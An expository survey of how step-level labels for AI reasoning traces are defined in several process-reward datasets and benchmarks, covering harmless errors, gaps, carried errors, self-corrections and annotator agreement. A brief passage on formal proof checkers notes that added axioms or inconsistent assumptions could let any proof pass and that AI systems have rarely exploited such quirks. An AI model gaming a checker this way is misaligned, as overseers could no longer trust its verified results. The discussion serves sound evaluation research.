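Yeadon and colleagues cover this case explicitly. They count irrelevant statements as errors only if they are false, even when they have no effect on the requested result. Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to document every error, "no matter how minor". They follow mathematics competitions, where a solution has to be correct throughout to get full points. Zheng and colleagues list misunderstood mathematical concepts among their errors, so their annotators would probably mark the step wrong too. Under DeepMind's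 2022 rule, the step fails the truth clause, unless the annotator takes the word "major" to exclude it. The annotator who marked the rounding error in Carl's cookie problem evidently didn't read the word that way.

PRM800K's instructions are less clear because two parts of them can conflict. A false statement makes a step Bad, but one section is headed "Focus on substance, not nitpicks". In a sample solution from Uesato and colleagues, the doctors at a hospital see patients for 12,000 minutes a day, and the model writes "So they are paid 12000/60=200 hours". The sentence is false as written, because 200 hours is how long the doctors work, not what they are paid. But the meaning is clear, and on the next line the model correctly multiplies 200 by their hourly rate. One labeller might fail the sentence because it is false, while another might pass it to avoid nitpicking.

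Perhaps the two instructions are consistent if "nitpicks" means faults in wording. The sentence about the doctors would then pass because it has an obvious true reading, while "12 is prime" would be Bad because it has none.

Harmless errors are common among solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the errors in their 24 faulty traces with correct answers by the part each error played in the solution:

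| Part the error played | Traces |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or corrected later | 8 |
| In an extra claim that the answer didn't need | 7 |
| In a calculation, without changing the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

In a problem about the amplitude of a wave that passes through a slab of material, one of the extra claims misdescribed the wave's phase, which the question didn't ask about. In one of the calculations, the model wrongly included an extra factor of either 1 or −1 in two places. The factor had the same value in both, so it cancelled when the model multiplied the two together.

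If the labels are meant to find correct answers that aren't supported by a valid argument, the strict rule flags 24 traces (16% of those with correct answers), but only two (about 1%) qualify.

Still, annotators may find it hard to tell a harmless error from a serious one. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to count how many of a set of values were below 14. It claimed that two of them were exactly equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was right. Yeadon and colleagues treated this as a failure of the main argument because the model based its count on the supposed equality. Another annotator might have grouped it with the calculation errors that didn't affect the answer. Annotators who record every false claim don't have to make this judgement, and a researcher who cares only about serious errors can sort the claims afterwards.

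The strict rule does more harm when annotators record only the first error, because a trivial slip can hide an important mistake. In one example from the physics project, a solver writes in step 2 that a body falls from a height of 2R, although the problem gives R, and uses 2R from then on. In step 7 the solver makes a separate mistake, which determines the final number. The correct label is step 2, so the mistake in step 7 goes unrecorded. PRM800K has the same weakness. Pandit and colleagues had annotators label every step, so "12 is prime" would make only one step's label negative, and later errors would still appear in the data.

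### Missing justification

In another sample solution from Uesato and colleagues, Castle buys 3 boxes of one cereal and 5 of another this week, after buying 4 boxes last week. The task is to find how many more boxes she bought this week. The model writes that she bought 4 boxes last week and 3 + 5 = 8 this week, then gives the final answer, 4, without writing the subtraction 8 − 4.

This is a gap, a place where a step omits reasoning needed to justify its claim. Hardly anyone would object to it in a problem about cereal. In an Olympiad proof, though, the omitted part may be the whole difficulty. The guidelines treat a true step with missing reasoning as follows:

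| Guideline | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | passes, since it is true and the solution can continue |
| Lightman and colleagues | passes if the labeller can confirm it in about 30 seconds |
| Zheng and colleagues | fails if the missing justification affects the solution's validity |
| Pandit and colleagues | fails if it doesn't follow from earlier correct steps or misuses a cited result |
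| Yeadon and colleagues | passes |

The strictest of these rules comes from Hard2Verify, a benchmark made up mostly of proofs. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to write complete, detailed solutions. They kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and annotators marked 780 of the steps incorrect. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were marked correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no incorrect steps.

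When a step cites a theorem, these annotators have to check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the solver has stated and applied its conclusion correctly. By Weyl's equidistribution theorem, for example, the fractional parts of α, 2α, 3α and so on spread evenly between 0 and 1 if α is irrational. An annotator who sees the theorem in a proof has to confirm that α is irrational, because if α is 1/2, say, the fractional parts only alternate between 1/2 and 0. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models for such checks, whereas PRM800K labellers were supposed to fail a step that relied on anything they couldn't find with a quick search.

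A similar rule applies when a step claims that a new case follows "by a similar argument". The annotator has to work out whether the earlier argument carries over, and penalises the step if it doesn't. For example, a solver might show that a < b implies ax < bx for positive x and then say that negative x is similar, which is false because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. If the argument does carry over, the step seems to pass even though the solver never wrote it out for the new case.

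The annotators sometimes asked for more than this. In one IMO-level solution, they objected that a step citing Weyl's theorem did not specify the estimate it used or the choice of n. In another solution, the model proved only that two polynomials agreed at a single input, then concluded that they were identical. The annotators noted that their coefficients "need not match". For example, x² and 2x both equal 4 when x is 2, but they are different polynomials.

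The best argument for marking a step with a gap as incorrect is that the task in a proof is to give the justification. A checker that accepts every true step would accept a one-line proof. The prompt also required complete proofs, so a model that left out a hard part had not followed it.

Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted derivation or a plausible but unsupported claim as an error. If the solver skips a derivation and the next claim is false, the annotator marks the false claim. Their questions have short answers that a correct trace must reach, so unsupported claims are less of a problem than in a proof. The rule also spares annotators from deciding how much explanation is enough, which depends on the reader. Physicists can check whether an equation is false by working it out, but they may never agree on whether it needed more explanation.

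Oddly, this policy treats a bad reason as worse than no reason, as another of their traces illustrates. The question was whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is a different quantity, so the trace counts as faulty. If the model had written only that the frequency goes down, the unsupported claim would presumably have passed. A model trained on such labels might therefore learn to explain less.

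Zheng and colleagues take a position in between. Their list has four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as wrong calculations or misapplied formulas;
- logical errors, such as invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions;
- conceptual errors, where the solver misunderstands an idea or the problem;
- completeness errors, where the solver omits conditions, constraints or justifications and this affects the solution's validity.

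The condition about validity probably exists to let harmless omissions pass. Suppose a solver divides an equation by x without mentioning that x can't be 0. The omission is harmless if x is given as positive, but the solver may lose a solution if x could be 0. "Validity" could also refer to the argument, in which case a large unexplained jump would be an error even if its conclusion is true. The list is open-ended and doesn't specify which meaning applies. Annotators were also encouraged to rely on their own expertise, so they may have treated gaps differently.

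Automatic checkers seem to be lenient about gaps. On several IMO-level problems that Pandit and colleagues examined, one open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, repeatedly accepted claims with partial or weak support, including the ones about Weyl's theorem and the polynomials. Over the whole benchmark, it accepted 97% of the steps that people had accepted, but rejected only 37% of those they had rejected.

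Part of this may come from the prompt. The annotators' instructions require a step to follow from earlier steps. The models' prompt defines a correct step as one whose content is correct and "logically consistent" with what came before. This is a much weaker condition, because a true claim without any support is consistent with the earlier steps. But GPT-5 caught 79% of the failed steps with the same prompt, so the wording can't explain everything.

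### Missing cases

A solution can be incomplete although nothing in its working is false. In the PRM800K example of x² + x = 0, which has the solutions 0 and −1, the factoring and the division by a non-zero x are both acceptable steps. The instructions then consider different endings, two of which belong to a proof that every solution is an integer:

| Ending | Label of the last step |
|---|---|
| Answer: x = −1 | Bad |
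| Since −1 is an integer, we are done. QED | Bad |
| −1 is an integer, and so is the remaining case, 0. QED | Great |

The answer x = −1 is wrong because the equation has another solution. The incomplete proof is harder to label because its conclusion, that all the solutions are integers, is true. Its only false statement is that the proof is finished, so a labeller who checked only the mathematical claims could pass every line.

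Pandit and colleagues use the same rule for proofs, explaining that when the error is an omission, the annotator has no obvious step to mark. If the whole proof misses a case, the annotator fails the last step. If the proof of an intermediate result misses a case, the annotator fails the step that states the result and any later steps that depend on it.

In their example, a solver wants to prove something for all real numbers and treats positive and negative numbers separately. For the positive numbers, the solver proves the claim only for integers. The annotator should fail the step that concludes the positive case, because it leaves out numbers such as 1/2. (The example also leaves out zero, which is neither positive nor negative. By the same rule, the last step of the proof should fail for that reason too.)

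Blaming the conclusion makes sense because nothing has gone wrong before it. After the line that divides by x, the solver can still write "and if x is 0, the equation also holds". The solver rules this out only by concluding. But the label may be far from the cause. A solver might choose an incomplete set of cases in step 3 of a proof and conclude in step 20. A checker that points to step 3 has found the flaw, but it gets no credit on a benchmark that records step 20 as the error.

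Sometimes an earlier line is false. In the solution that cites Weyl's theorem, the model writes numbers α that aren't even integers as an odd integer plus a fraction of at least 2/3. The annotators objected that this ignores numbers like 2.2, which are an even integer plus a fraction below 1/3. If a solver claims that the listed cases are the only ones, that claim is false and an annotator can mark it as soon as it appears. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, the first error is the earliest false assertion, so it would be this claim. If the solver makes no such claim and reaches a true conclusion, the missing case might not count as an error.

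Missing cases may also explain some of the solutions that have a wrong final answer but no step that annotators considered wrong. Zheng and colleagues discarded all such solutions, which were rare (under 1%) and mostly on Olympiad-level problems. A wrong reference answer would have the same effect.

### Problems with more than one reading

Some disagreements about a step come from ambiguous wording in the problem. In one GSM8K problem, two people catch 15 starfish, 9 sea horses and 8 clownfish between them, and the question is how many fish they caught. The expected answer is 32, but starfish aren't fish, so a careful reader could answer 17. The statement "they caught 32 fish" is true only if "fish" in the question includes starfish.

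The physics questions had similar problems. One question, about metal fatigue, requires a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets a different answer without making a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of their 90 questions because of ambiguities or other defects. They also found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed.

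Most projects remove such problems, as Uesato and colleagues did. PRM800K labellers could report a problem as broken, and OpenAI kept the report in the data file, so users can filter out those solutions. Removing these problems is probably better than making annotators guess which reading the writer intended, but it means the labels offer little guidance on steps that state an assumption, such as "I will count starfish as fish".

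### What a formal proof checker settles

A formal proof checker removes much of the uncertainty about gaps. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize large bodies of mathematical literature, describes how mathematicians write the definitions, statement and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and how a small trusted program called the *kernel* checks them. The kernel accepts an inference only if it follows by one of a fixed set of rules. Nobody has to decide whether a jump is small enough for a good student to follow, because any larger jump must be broken into inferences the rules allow, often with automated tools.

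The checker also catches missing cases. Suppose the formal statement is that if x² + x = 0, then x is 0 or −1. Lean will reject a proof that covers only non-zero x, because it leaves part of the statement unproved.

Formalizing a proof can reveal gaps that readers overlook. At the request of the paper's author, GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalizing *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) in Lean. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in the arguments for two of the cases. Several independent reviews by AI systems had missed these gaps. The model repaired both the arguments and their formal versions.

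But a checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. In the equation example, a solver could add the assumption that x is not 0 and prove that if x² + x = 0, then x = −1. Lean would accept this because it is true, but it doesn't solve the original problem. Similarly, in the equidistribution project, a comparison with the manuscript after the eight days showed that the kernel had checked a weaker theorem. Two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's own assumptions.

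Added axioms cause similar trouble. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, estimates that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns about inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such assumptions can let a proof of any statement pass the checker. He says AI systems have rarely exploited such quirks so far. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but the list omits hypotheses in the theorem's statement, so a person still has to read the statement.

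The kernel also doesn't check whether a step is relevant. A proof that 36 pens make 18 pairs would pass even if no later line used it. The kernel would reject any proof that 12 is prime, but a solver could still write "12 is prime" in a comment, which the kernel ignores.

The symbolic prover that Chi and Wang use to check their planted errors can miss steps that apply a rule backwards or reason in a circle, because the claims in those steps may still be compatible with the rule. Chi and Wang therefore check the direction of the rule and the order of the steps separately. They also note that their method is best suited to subjects with a fairly explicit logical form.

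Before a kernel can check a trace written in ordinary English, a person or a model has to translate it, choosing a meaning for each sentence and filling in whatever the solver left out. For the cereal problem, the translator would add 8 − 4 = 4 and the proof would pass, but the annotator would still have to decide whether the solver should have written that line.

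## Steps after an error, and abandoned attempts

Pens cost $3 and pads cost $5. A customer buys 4 pens and 2 pads and pays with $30. How much change do they get? The answer is $8, but suppose a model writes:

1. 4 × 3 = 13, so the pens cost $13.
2. 2 × 5 = 10, so the pads cost $10.
3. 13 + 10 = 23, so the total is $23.
4. 30 − 23 = 7, so the change is $7.

The first step is wrong. The second is unrelated to the first, and the last two are *carried errors*, meaning sound reasoning from a wrong earlier step. Annotators could reasonably label these four steps in three different ways.

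### Three rules for later steps

The trace can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one step to another whenever the second uses the first. Let P(t) be the set of earlier steps that step t uses directly. In this trace, P(1) and P(2) are empty, P(3) = {1, 2} and P(4) = {3}.

Under the *own-merits rule*, the annotator takes whatever the step uses as given and checks only what the step adds:

a_t = 1 if step t makes no new mistake, and a_t = 0 if it does.

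Under the *dependency rule*, a step also fails if any step it uses has failed:

b_t = a_t × (the product of b_s over all s in P(t)),

where the product is 1 if P(t) is empty. The failure travels along the arrows, so step 4 fails even though it uses the 13 only through the total.

Under the *prefix rule*, a step fails if there is a mistake anywhere up to that point, whether or not the step uses it:

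c_t = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_t.

| Step | Own merits | Dependency | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 13 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | right | right | wrong |
| 13 + 10 = 23 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 30 − 23 = 7 | right | wrong | wrong |

The share of correct steps is 75%, 25% or 0%, depending on the rule. But all three rules give the same labels to the first mistake and every step before it, and they classify the same traces as free of mistakes. A benchmark that tests only for the position of the first error, as ProcessBench does, therefore gives the same results under all of them. The choice of rule matters when a project labels steps after the first error or trains a model on them.

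None of the rules is equivalent to checking whether a step is true. "The total is $23" is false but passes when judged on its own merits. If the model had added that the customer can afford everything because 23 is less than 30, that conclusion would be true but would fail the dependency rule. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the third step had been 13 + 10 = 22, the change would have come out as $8, which is the right answer but would fail the dependency rule.

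The own-merits rule preserves the most information about mistakes. In the physics example that uses a height of 2R instead of R, an annotator following this rule marks both mistakes, in steps 2 and 7. Under the prefix rule, the annotator marks every step from step 2 on as wrong, so the labels don't show the second mistake. The dependency rule also hides it if step 7 uses the 2R.

The drawback is that the annotator has to reason from false premises. This is easy when the error is a 13 in place of a 12, but much harder in a proof, where a false lemma may contradict the problem statement.

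### How the guidelines treat carried errors

Uesato and colleagues used the prefix rule to convert one click into a label for every step. The annotation tool Potato offers something similar. Its documentation page, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the software fills in the other labels. The page cites PRM800K as a basis for the tool, although PRM800K's labellers left the steps after the first error blank.

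Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first negative step. First, they wanted to compare process labels with outcome labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and process labels add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given process labels a further advantage. Second, the two kinds of label take a similar amount of work when there is no easily checked final answer, because judging whether a solution is correct then amounts to looking for its first mistake.

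Both reasons concern the experiment, not what a later step's label ought to mean. These data contain few steps that follow a mistake, but a PRM trained on them scores whole solutions at test time, including any steps after an error. This probably does little harm when solutions are ranked by the product of their step scores, because one low score already makes the product low. It matters more to someone who reads the later scores as judgements of those steps.

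Pandit and colleagues follow the dependency rule, counting a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from one. A later step that doesn't use the mistake can still be correct. They explicitly reject "Error Carried Forward" grading, in which school exams give marks for correct working that starts from a wrong number.

Their competition standard is a good reason to fail the whole solution, which fails under all three rules anyway, but not a reason to fail a sound inference from a false lemma. A better reason to fail that inference may be that a step in a proof is supposed to prove something, and this one doesn't. Of the three tasks in their benchmark, only judging every step depends on the choice of rule, since judging whole solutions and finding the first error would have the same correct answers under all three.

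*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a step's local validity and its part in spreading an error. The benchmark has labels for 23,497 steps in 3,872 traces of models answering questions about audio clips. Two language models drafted the labels. People then spot-checked the traces where the drafts agreed and labelled the rest themselves.

A step is *locally valid* if it follows from the context just before it without a new unsupported observation or a bad inference. After an error, a locally valid step passes if it only restates or organises what the trace has established. It fails if it treats the error as fact and uses it to advance the reasoning, such as by ruling out an answer choice. Suppose a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later chooses an answer because of the bark. The later step is also wrong, and annotators classify it,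 like the original mistake, as a false claim about the recording's contents rather than as bad reasoning.

This amounts to the dependency rule with an exception for restatements. In the shopping example, "So far we have $13 for pens and $10 for pads" would pass and the total of $23 would fail. The exception means a false sentence can get the label "correct", but it keeps a recap from counting as a new error.

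The choice of rule affects many labels in this benchmark. The traces average about six steps, and first errors are most common around steps 2 and 3, so the prefix rule would mark most steps in a typical faulty trace as wrong. Under Zhao and colleagues' own rule, 41% of all steps count as wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also graded carried errors by degree when they tested models as checkers. The models scored each step from −1 to +1. The prompt recommended about −0.6 to −0.8 for a step that carried an earlier error forward when the original mistake deserved −0.8 to −1.0, on the grounds that spreading a mistake is somewhat less bad than making it.

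### Recording what each step uses

The dependency rule needs a graph of which steps rely on which, and annotators usually have to imagine it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes the graph explicit. It defines a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so the step can't be verified if any one of them is removed. A step has a *native error* if it is wrong in itself (a_t = 0). It has an *accumulation error* if its own reasoning is fine (a_t = 1) but one of its premises is incorrect (b_t = 0).

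Their method has a language model identify each step's premises. The model then checks the step's calculations on their own and checks its logic using only those premises. A program then follows the links through the graph and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one.

They tested this on solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels, and when two of the authors checked 71 of them, they found problems with 4 of the premise annotations and 5 of the error labels. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B classified steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers:

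| What the model saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Only the premises it had identified | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |

Part of the improvement on accumulation errors comes from the model no longer having to recognise them. It only has to find the original mistake and the links between steps, and the program then identifies the later steps that depend on that mistake. The 12% suggests that a model reading from top to bottom tends to accept a total of $23 that follows from 13 and 10. Human annotators may do the same if their instructions don't mention carried errors.

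Mukherjee and colleagues worry most about missing premises, since a superfluous one doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a step. But a superfluous link can lead to a wrong label. If someone linked the price of the pads to the price of the pens, 2 × 5 = 10 would be labelled a carried error. On MATH, GPT-4o found about 90% of the reference premises, but only 69% of the links it proposed were in the reference. Some extra links are harmless. For example, linking the change directly to the price of the pens makes no difference, because the change already depends on that price through the total.

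A step can also follow from more than one set of premises. Suppose a solver writes 4 × 3 = 13, notes that 5 pens cost $15, and then writes that 4 pens cost less than $15. The last claim follows from either earlier line. It is a carried error if the solver inferred it from the first line but not if the solver used the second, and the text may not show which.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, avoid a single verdict by judging a step's premise and its conclusion separately. They study solutions to logic puzzles, but their categories also fit the shopping example:

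| Premise | Conclusion | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | logically sound step | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| correct | incorrect | deductive failure | 4 × 3 = 13 |
| incorrect | incorrect | compounded failure | 13 + 10 = 23 |
| incorrect | correct | fortuitous correctness | 13 + 10 = 22 |

A fifth category covers sentences that only restate a clue or an earlier finding. For compounded failures, annotators also record whether the conclusion is wrong only because the premise was wrong or whether the step also adds a new fallacy.

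A researcher could work out most of the labels under all three rules from such a record, except for steps labeled as fortuitous correctness. That category covers both the bad sum 13 + 10 = 22, which fails when judged on its own, and the sound inference that $30 is enough because the total is $23, which passes. Fewer than 6% of the steps fell into this category for any of the five models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared, so few labels would be lost.

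### Attempts that come to nothing

Suppose a solver is working on x² + x − 1 = 0 and first tries to factor the left side using integers. This requires two integers that multiply to −1 and add to 1. The only integers that multiply to −1 are 1 and −1, which add to 0, so the solver gives up on factoring and uses the quadratic formula instead. The abandoned attempt is exploration. Every line is true, and the final answer doesn't rely on the attempt.

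Under the PRM800K instructions, trying to factor the equation could be rated Great even though it fails. Continuing to look for whole-number factors after ruling out the only pair would be rated Bad, because by then the dead end is obvious. But people differ in how quickly they see a dead end. A mathematics PhD student may see at a glance that the equation has no whole-number factors, while a high-school student has to try factoring it to find out.

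Yeadon and colleagues also let a trace propose an approach, test it and drop it without penalty. However, they count any false claim made along the way as an error, including a slip in the algebra that the solver uses to reject the approach. If the solver had written that 1 and −1 add up to 2, annotators would mark that step as an error even though nothing later relies on it.

This makes some sense, because a mistake can lead a solver to abandon an approach that works. For example, x² + x − 2 = 0 factors as (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0. A solver who miscalculates 2 − 1 as 3 might reject the factoring and switch to the quadratic formula. The final derivation would be sound, but the trace would still contain a false reason for switching.

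The definition applies to a step that "commits to" a false claim, so guesses and suppositions should not count as errors. A solver who writes "maybe this factors" hasn't claimed that it does. A proof by contradiction may begin with "suppose √2 is a fraction". An annotator who marked that line as an error, or treated everything after it as a carried error, would reject every such proof.

Long traces contain many of these detours. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduced DeltaBench, which has 1,236 traces averaging about 4,400 tokens. The researchers grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, each covering one subtask. Annotators answered separate questions about each section:

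- Does it introduce a new strategy?
- Does it help lead to the right answer?
- Does it contain an error, and if so, where is the first one?
- Does the model reflect on its work, and is the reflection correct?

With separate answers, an annotator can record a failed attempt at factoring as a new strategy that was free of errors but didn't help. With a single label, the annotator would have to mark it as good or bad. On average, annotators judged 27% of the reasoning unhelpful. He and colleagues had selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so the share may differ in ordinary output.

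### Mistakes the model corrects itself

Suppose that after reaching a total of $23, the model writes "Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, so the total is $22", and then gives the change as $8. The three rules treat this correction and the original continuation as follows:

| Step after "the total is $23" | Own merits | Dependency | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 − 23 = 7, so the change is $7 | right | wrong | wrong |
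| Wait, 4 × 3 is 12, so the total is $22 | right | right | wrong |

Only the dependency rule gives different labels to the step that fixes the mistake and the step that builds on it, because the correction mentions the 13 but doesn't use it as a premise. A PRM that has learned the prefix rule perfectly scores both steps at 0, and one that has learned the own-merits rule perfectly scores both at 1. Neither PRM's scores would help a developer select the correction as the model's next step.

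The prefix rule also becomes harsher as traces get longer. If each step has an independent 1% chance of containing a slip, 63% of 100-step traces contain at least one. Every step after the first slip then fails, even if the model fixes the slip in the next line and solves the problem.

PRM800K labellers could mark a correction as Great. But in phase 2 they stopped at the first negative step, so corrections labelled Great must be rare, because labellers could reach a correction only if they had missed or excused the mistake it corrects.

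Yeadon and colleagues mark a false claim even if the model later corrects it. In one of their traces, the model claimed that a quantum channel had a Choi rank of one. The Choi rank describes how many basic operations a channel combines. Several steps later, the model calculated the rank, found that it was d, the dimension of the system, and returned to the correct bound. They count the trace as faulty even though the final derivation doesn't use the false claim.

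This choice affects their results. Without the eight traces with abandoned or repaired errors, the share of correct answers with a reasoning error would fall from 16% to about 10%, unless some of the eight also contain a later error that the annotators had no reason to record.

The prompt that Zhao and colleagues gave the two models drafting their labels has nearly the opposite effect. Under this prompt, a false claim is an error only if it appears in the final answer or a later step uses it to derive that answer. Read literally, this means that neither 4 × 3 = 13 nor the total of $23 is an error if the model corrects them before calculating the change. A step that corrects, retracts or abandons an earlier error also counts as correct. The human reviewers' definition is less explicit, but it also requires an error to affect the validity of the reasoning.

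The prompt describes this as the ProcessBench convention, but Zheng and colleagues' own list of errors includes such a condition only for omissions, not for false statements.

Excusing mistakes that are later repaired is fair when judging the finished solution, but it creates a problem for a PRM that scores each step from its prefix. If two traces begin with 4 × 3 = 13 and only one later corrects it, the same step with the same prefix gets opposite labels. The PRM can at best estimate how often models repair such a slip, which is closer to a value function than to a judgement of the step. *InT*'s prompt skips errors that later steps correct or dispute, so training a PRM on its labels would create the same problem.

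*AbductionBench* (2026) is a benchmark for finding the best explanation of a set of observations. It prompts a language model judge to count corrections and unresolved contradictions separately in the numbered steps of a trace. A step is an *unresolved contradiction* if a later step contradicts it and the model that wrote the trace never acknowledges this. If the model does acknowledge the error and changes direction, the judge instead counts a *backtrack* at the step where that happens. Ruling out a hypothesis in the ordinary way isn't a backtrack, because the model isn't correcting itself.

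These counts can miss plain errors. In the original shopping trace, no later step contradicts the 13, so both counts are zero at every step even though the answer is wrong. The counts measure whether a trace is self-consistent, so an annotator would still have to judge whether its claims are true.

The following table shows how the projects treat 4 × 3 = 13 and the line that corrects it, reading each project's rules literally:

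| Project | The mistake | The correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | incorrect | incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues, phase 2 | negative | no label |
| Pandit and colleagues | incorrect | correct, as it doesn't derive from the mistake |
| Yeadon and colleagues | first error | no label |
| He and colleagues | error in its section | reflection in its section |
| Zhao and colleagues, drafting prompt | correct if the answer doesn't rely on it | correct |
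| *AbductionBench* | no mark | one backtrack |

Another approach is to label steps by what they do. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method with three types of step: ordinary solution steps, steps that report an error in the previous step, and fixed steps that replace the faulty one. This suggests that an annotator could check whether a reported error exists, since a model can also change a correct 12 to a 13. For a fixed step, the annotator could check whether the replacement is right.

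The annotation prompt in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) classifies each step as proposing, deducing, verifying or backtracking, based only on what the step does. Verifying means checking a result without yet giving up the current path. Backtracking covers both correcting an error and abandoning a dead end, so the label doesn't distinguish correcting a false claim from harmlessly changing approach.

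A correction needs its own assessment. About 68% of the reflections in DeltaBench were useless, in the sense that they didn't lead to the right answer. This standard is demanding, because a reflection may catch a real mistake in a trace that later goes wrong for another reason. Still, an annotator who credited every "wait" would often reward text that didn't help.

The timing of corrections may also matter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, annotated the severity of backtracking in each segment of 6,000 reasoning traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Isolated repairs early in a trace were often compatible with correct reasoning. Traces with wrong answers more often had moderate to severe backtracking that persisted and clustered late. Harder problems could cause both the late backtracking and the wrong answers, so the pattern doesn't show that backtracking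 is harmful. But it suggests that a rule that treats every repaired slip as a failure discards a useful distinction between a model that fixes one mistake and continues and a model that keeps backtracking.

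## How far annotators agree

Two annotators can label the same step differently for several reasons. One may have missed an error. They may understand the step equally well but read the guideline differently, as in DeepMind's problem about the bird, where one annotator could mark the misleading sum and another only the final answer. Or both labels may be defensible even when everyone understands the step and the guideline. OpenAI's instructions allow this for the list of powers of 2, where labellers choose when to switch from Great to Okay.

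Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. A second annotator may catch an error that the first missed. But if a rule can be read two ways, extra annotators only show which reading is more common, and someone has to rewrite the rule. If a step has no single right label, a stricter rule can make annotators agree, but the label it requires will be arbitrary, and recording both labels may be better.

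### Agreement by chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two people label the same way. It can be high even if they rarely agree about errors. If two people each flag 11% of traces at random, they agree on about 80% of traces, nearly always because neither flagged them.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

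Two recent projects show how much the correction matters. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how well AI agents reason, two people read records of agents at work and decided which of 17 types of error each record contained. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, pairs of practising physicians labelled 5,763 steps. The table compares them with two measurements by Uesato and colleagues:

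| Study | Judgement | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, training data | which step is the first wrong one | 92% | 0.915 |
| Uesato and colleagues, right-answer traces | whether the trace has a wrong step | 87% | 0.34 |
| *AlphaDiana* | whether a type of error is present | 86.8% | 0.472 |
| *MedPRMBench* | whether a step is wrong | 84.7% | 0.691 |

The physicians have the lowest raw agreement but the second-highest kappa. The kappa formula implies that they would have agreed on about half the steps by chance, compared with about 75% of decisions for the two people in the *AlphaDiana* study. But the physicians started from labels that software had proposed. If both accepted a proposal, they counted as agreeing, so they might have agreed less often without the proposals.

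### Clear mistakes and subtle ones

Uesato and colleagues removed the work of four annotators who had agreed with the others less than 75% of the time on problems with duplicate labels. They read the disputed cases and found that these annotators had typically made errors. Annotators also tended to agree with their colleagues either often or seldom, with few in between. Both findings suggest that the main problem was careless or mistaken labelling, since an unclear rule would probably have affected everyone.

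The 92% in the table is for the annotators who remained. The researchers acknowledge that it is probably a little too high, because they measured it on the same duplicates they had used to decide whom to remove.

Agreement was much weaker on traces with right answers, where kappa was 0.34. The researchers explain that mistakes are often fairly clear-cut in solutions with wrong answers but can be more subtle in solutions with right ones. The two kappas aren't strictly comparable, because one measures agreement on locating a step and the other on judging a whole trace, but 0.34 is low for any task.

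The low kappa explains the wide ranges in the results. For the model that averaged 19.8%, both raters objected to 7.9% of traces, and at least one objected to 31.7%. For the model with the lowest average, 3.4%, at least one rater objected to 6.8% of traces, but the two never objected to the same trace. Across all ten models, both raters objected to only about 18% of the traces that either of them flagged.

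The true rate of faulty traces depends on why the raters disagreed. If every objection raised by only one rater was a false alarm, the first model's true rate is 7.9%. If the raters never raised a false alarm and each independently noticed the same fraction of the faulty traces, that fraction would be 7.9/19.8, or about 40%, and the true rate would be about 50%. The true rate is presumably between these two figures. Some objections were certainly mistaken, such as the one to a blank line in the starfish problem, but raters who agree this rarely are probably missing errors too.

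Annotators can agree closely on where a mistake occurs. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked people without special expertise to find the first mistake in traces of four simple tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. In one word-sorting trace, for example, the model drops "hypochlorite" from the list. At least three people labelled each of the 300 traces per task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), was between 0.979 and 0.998.

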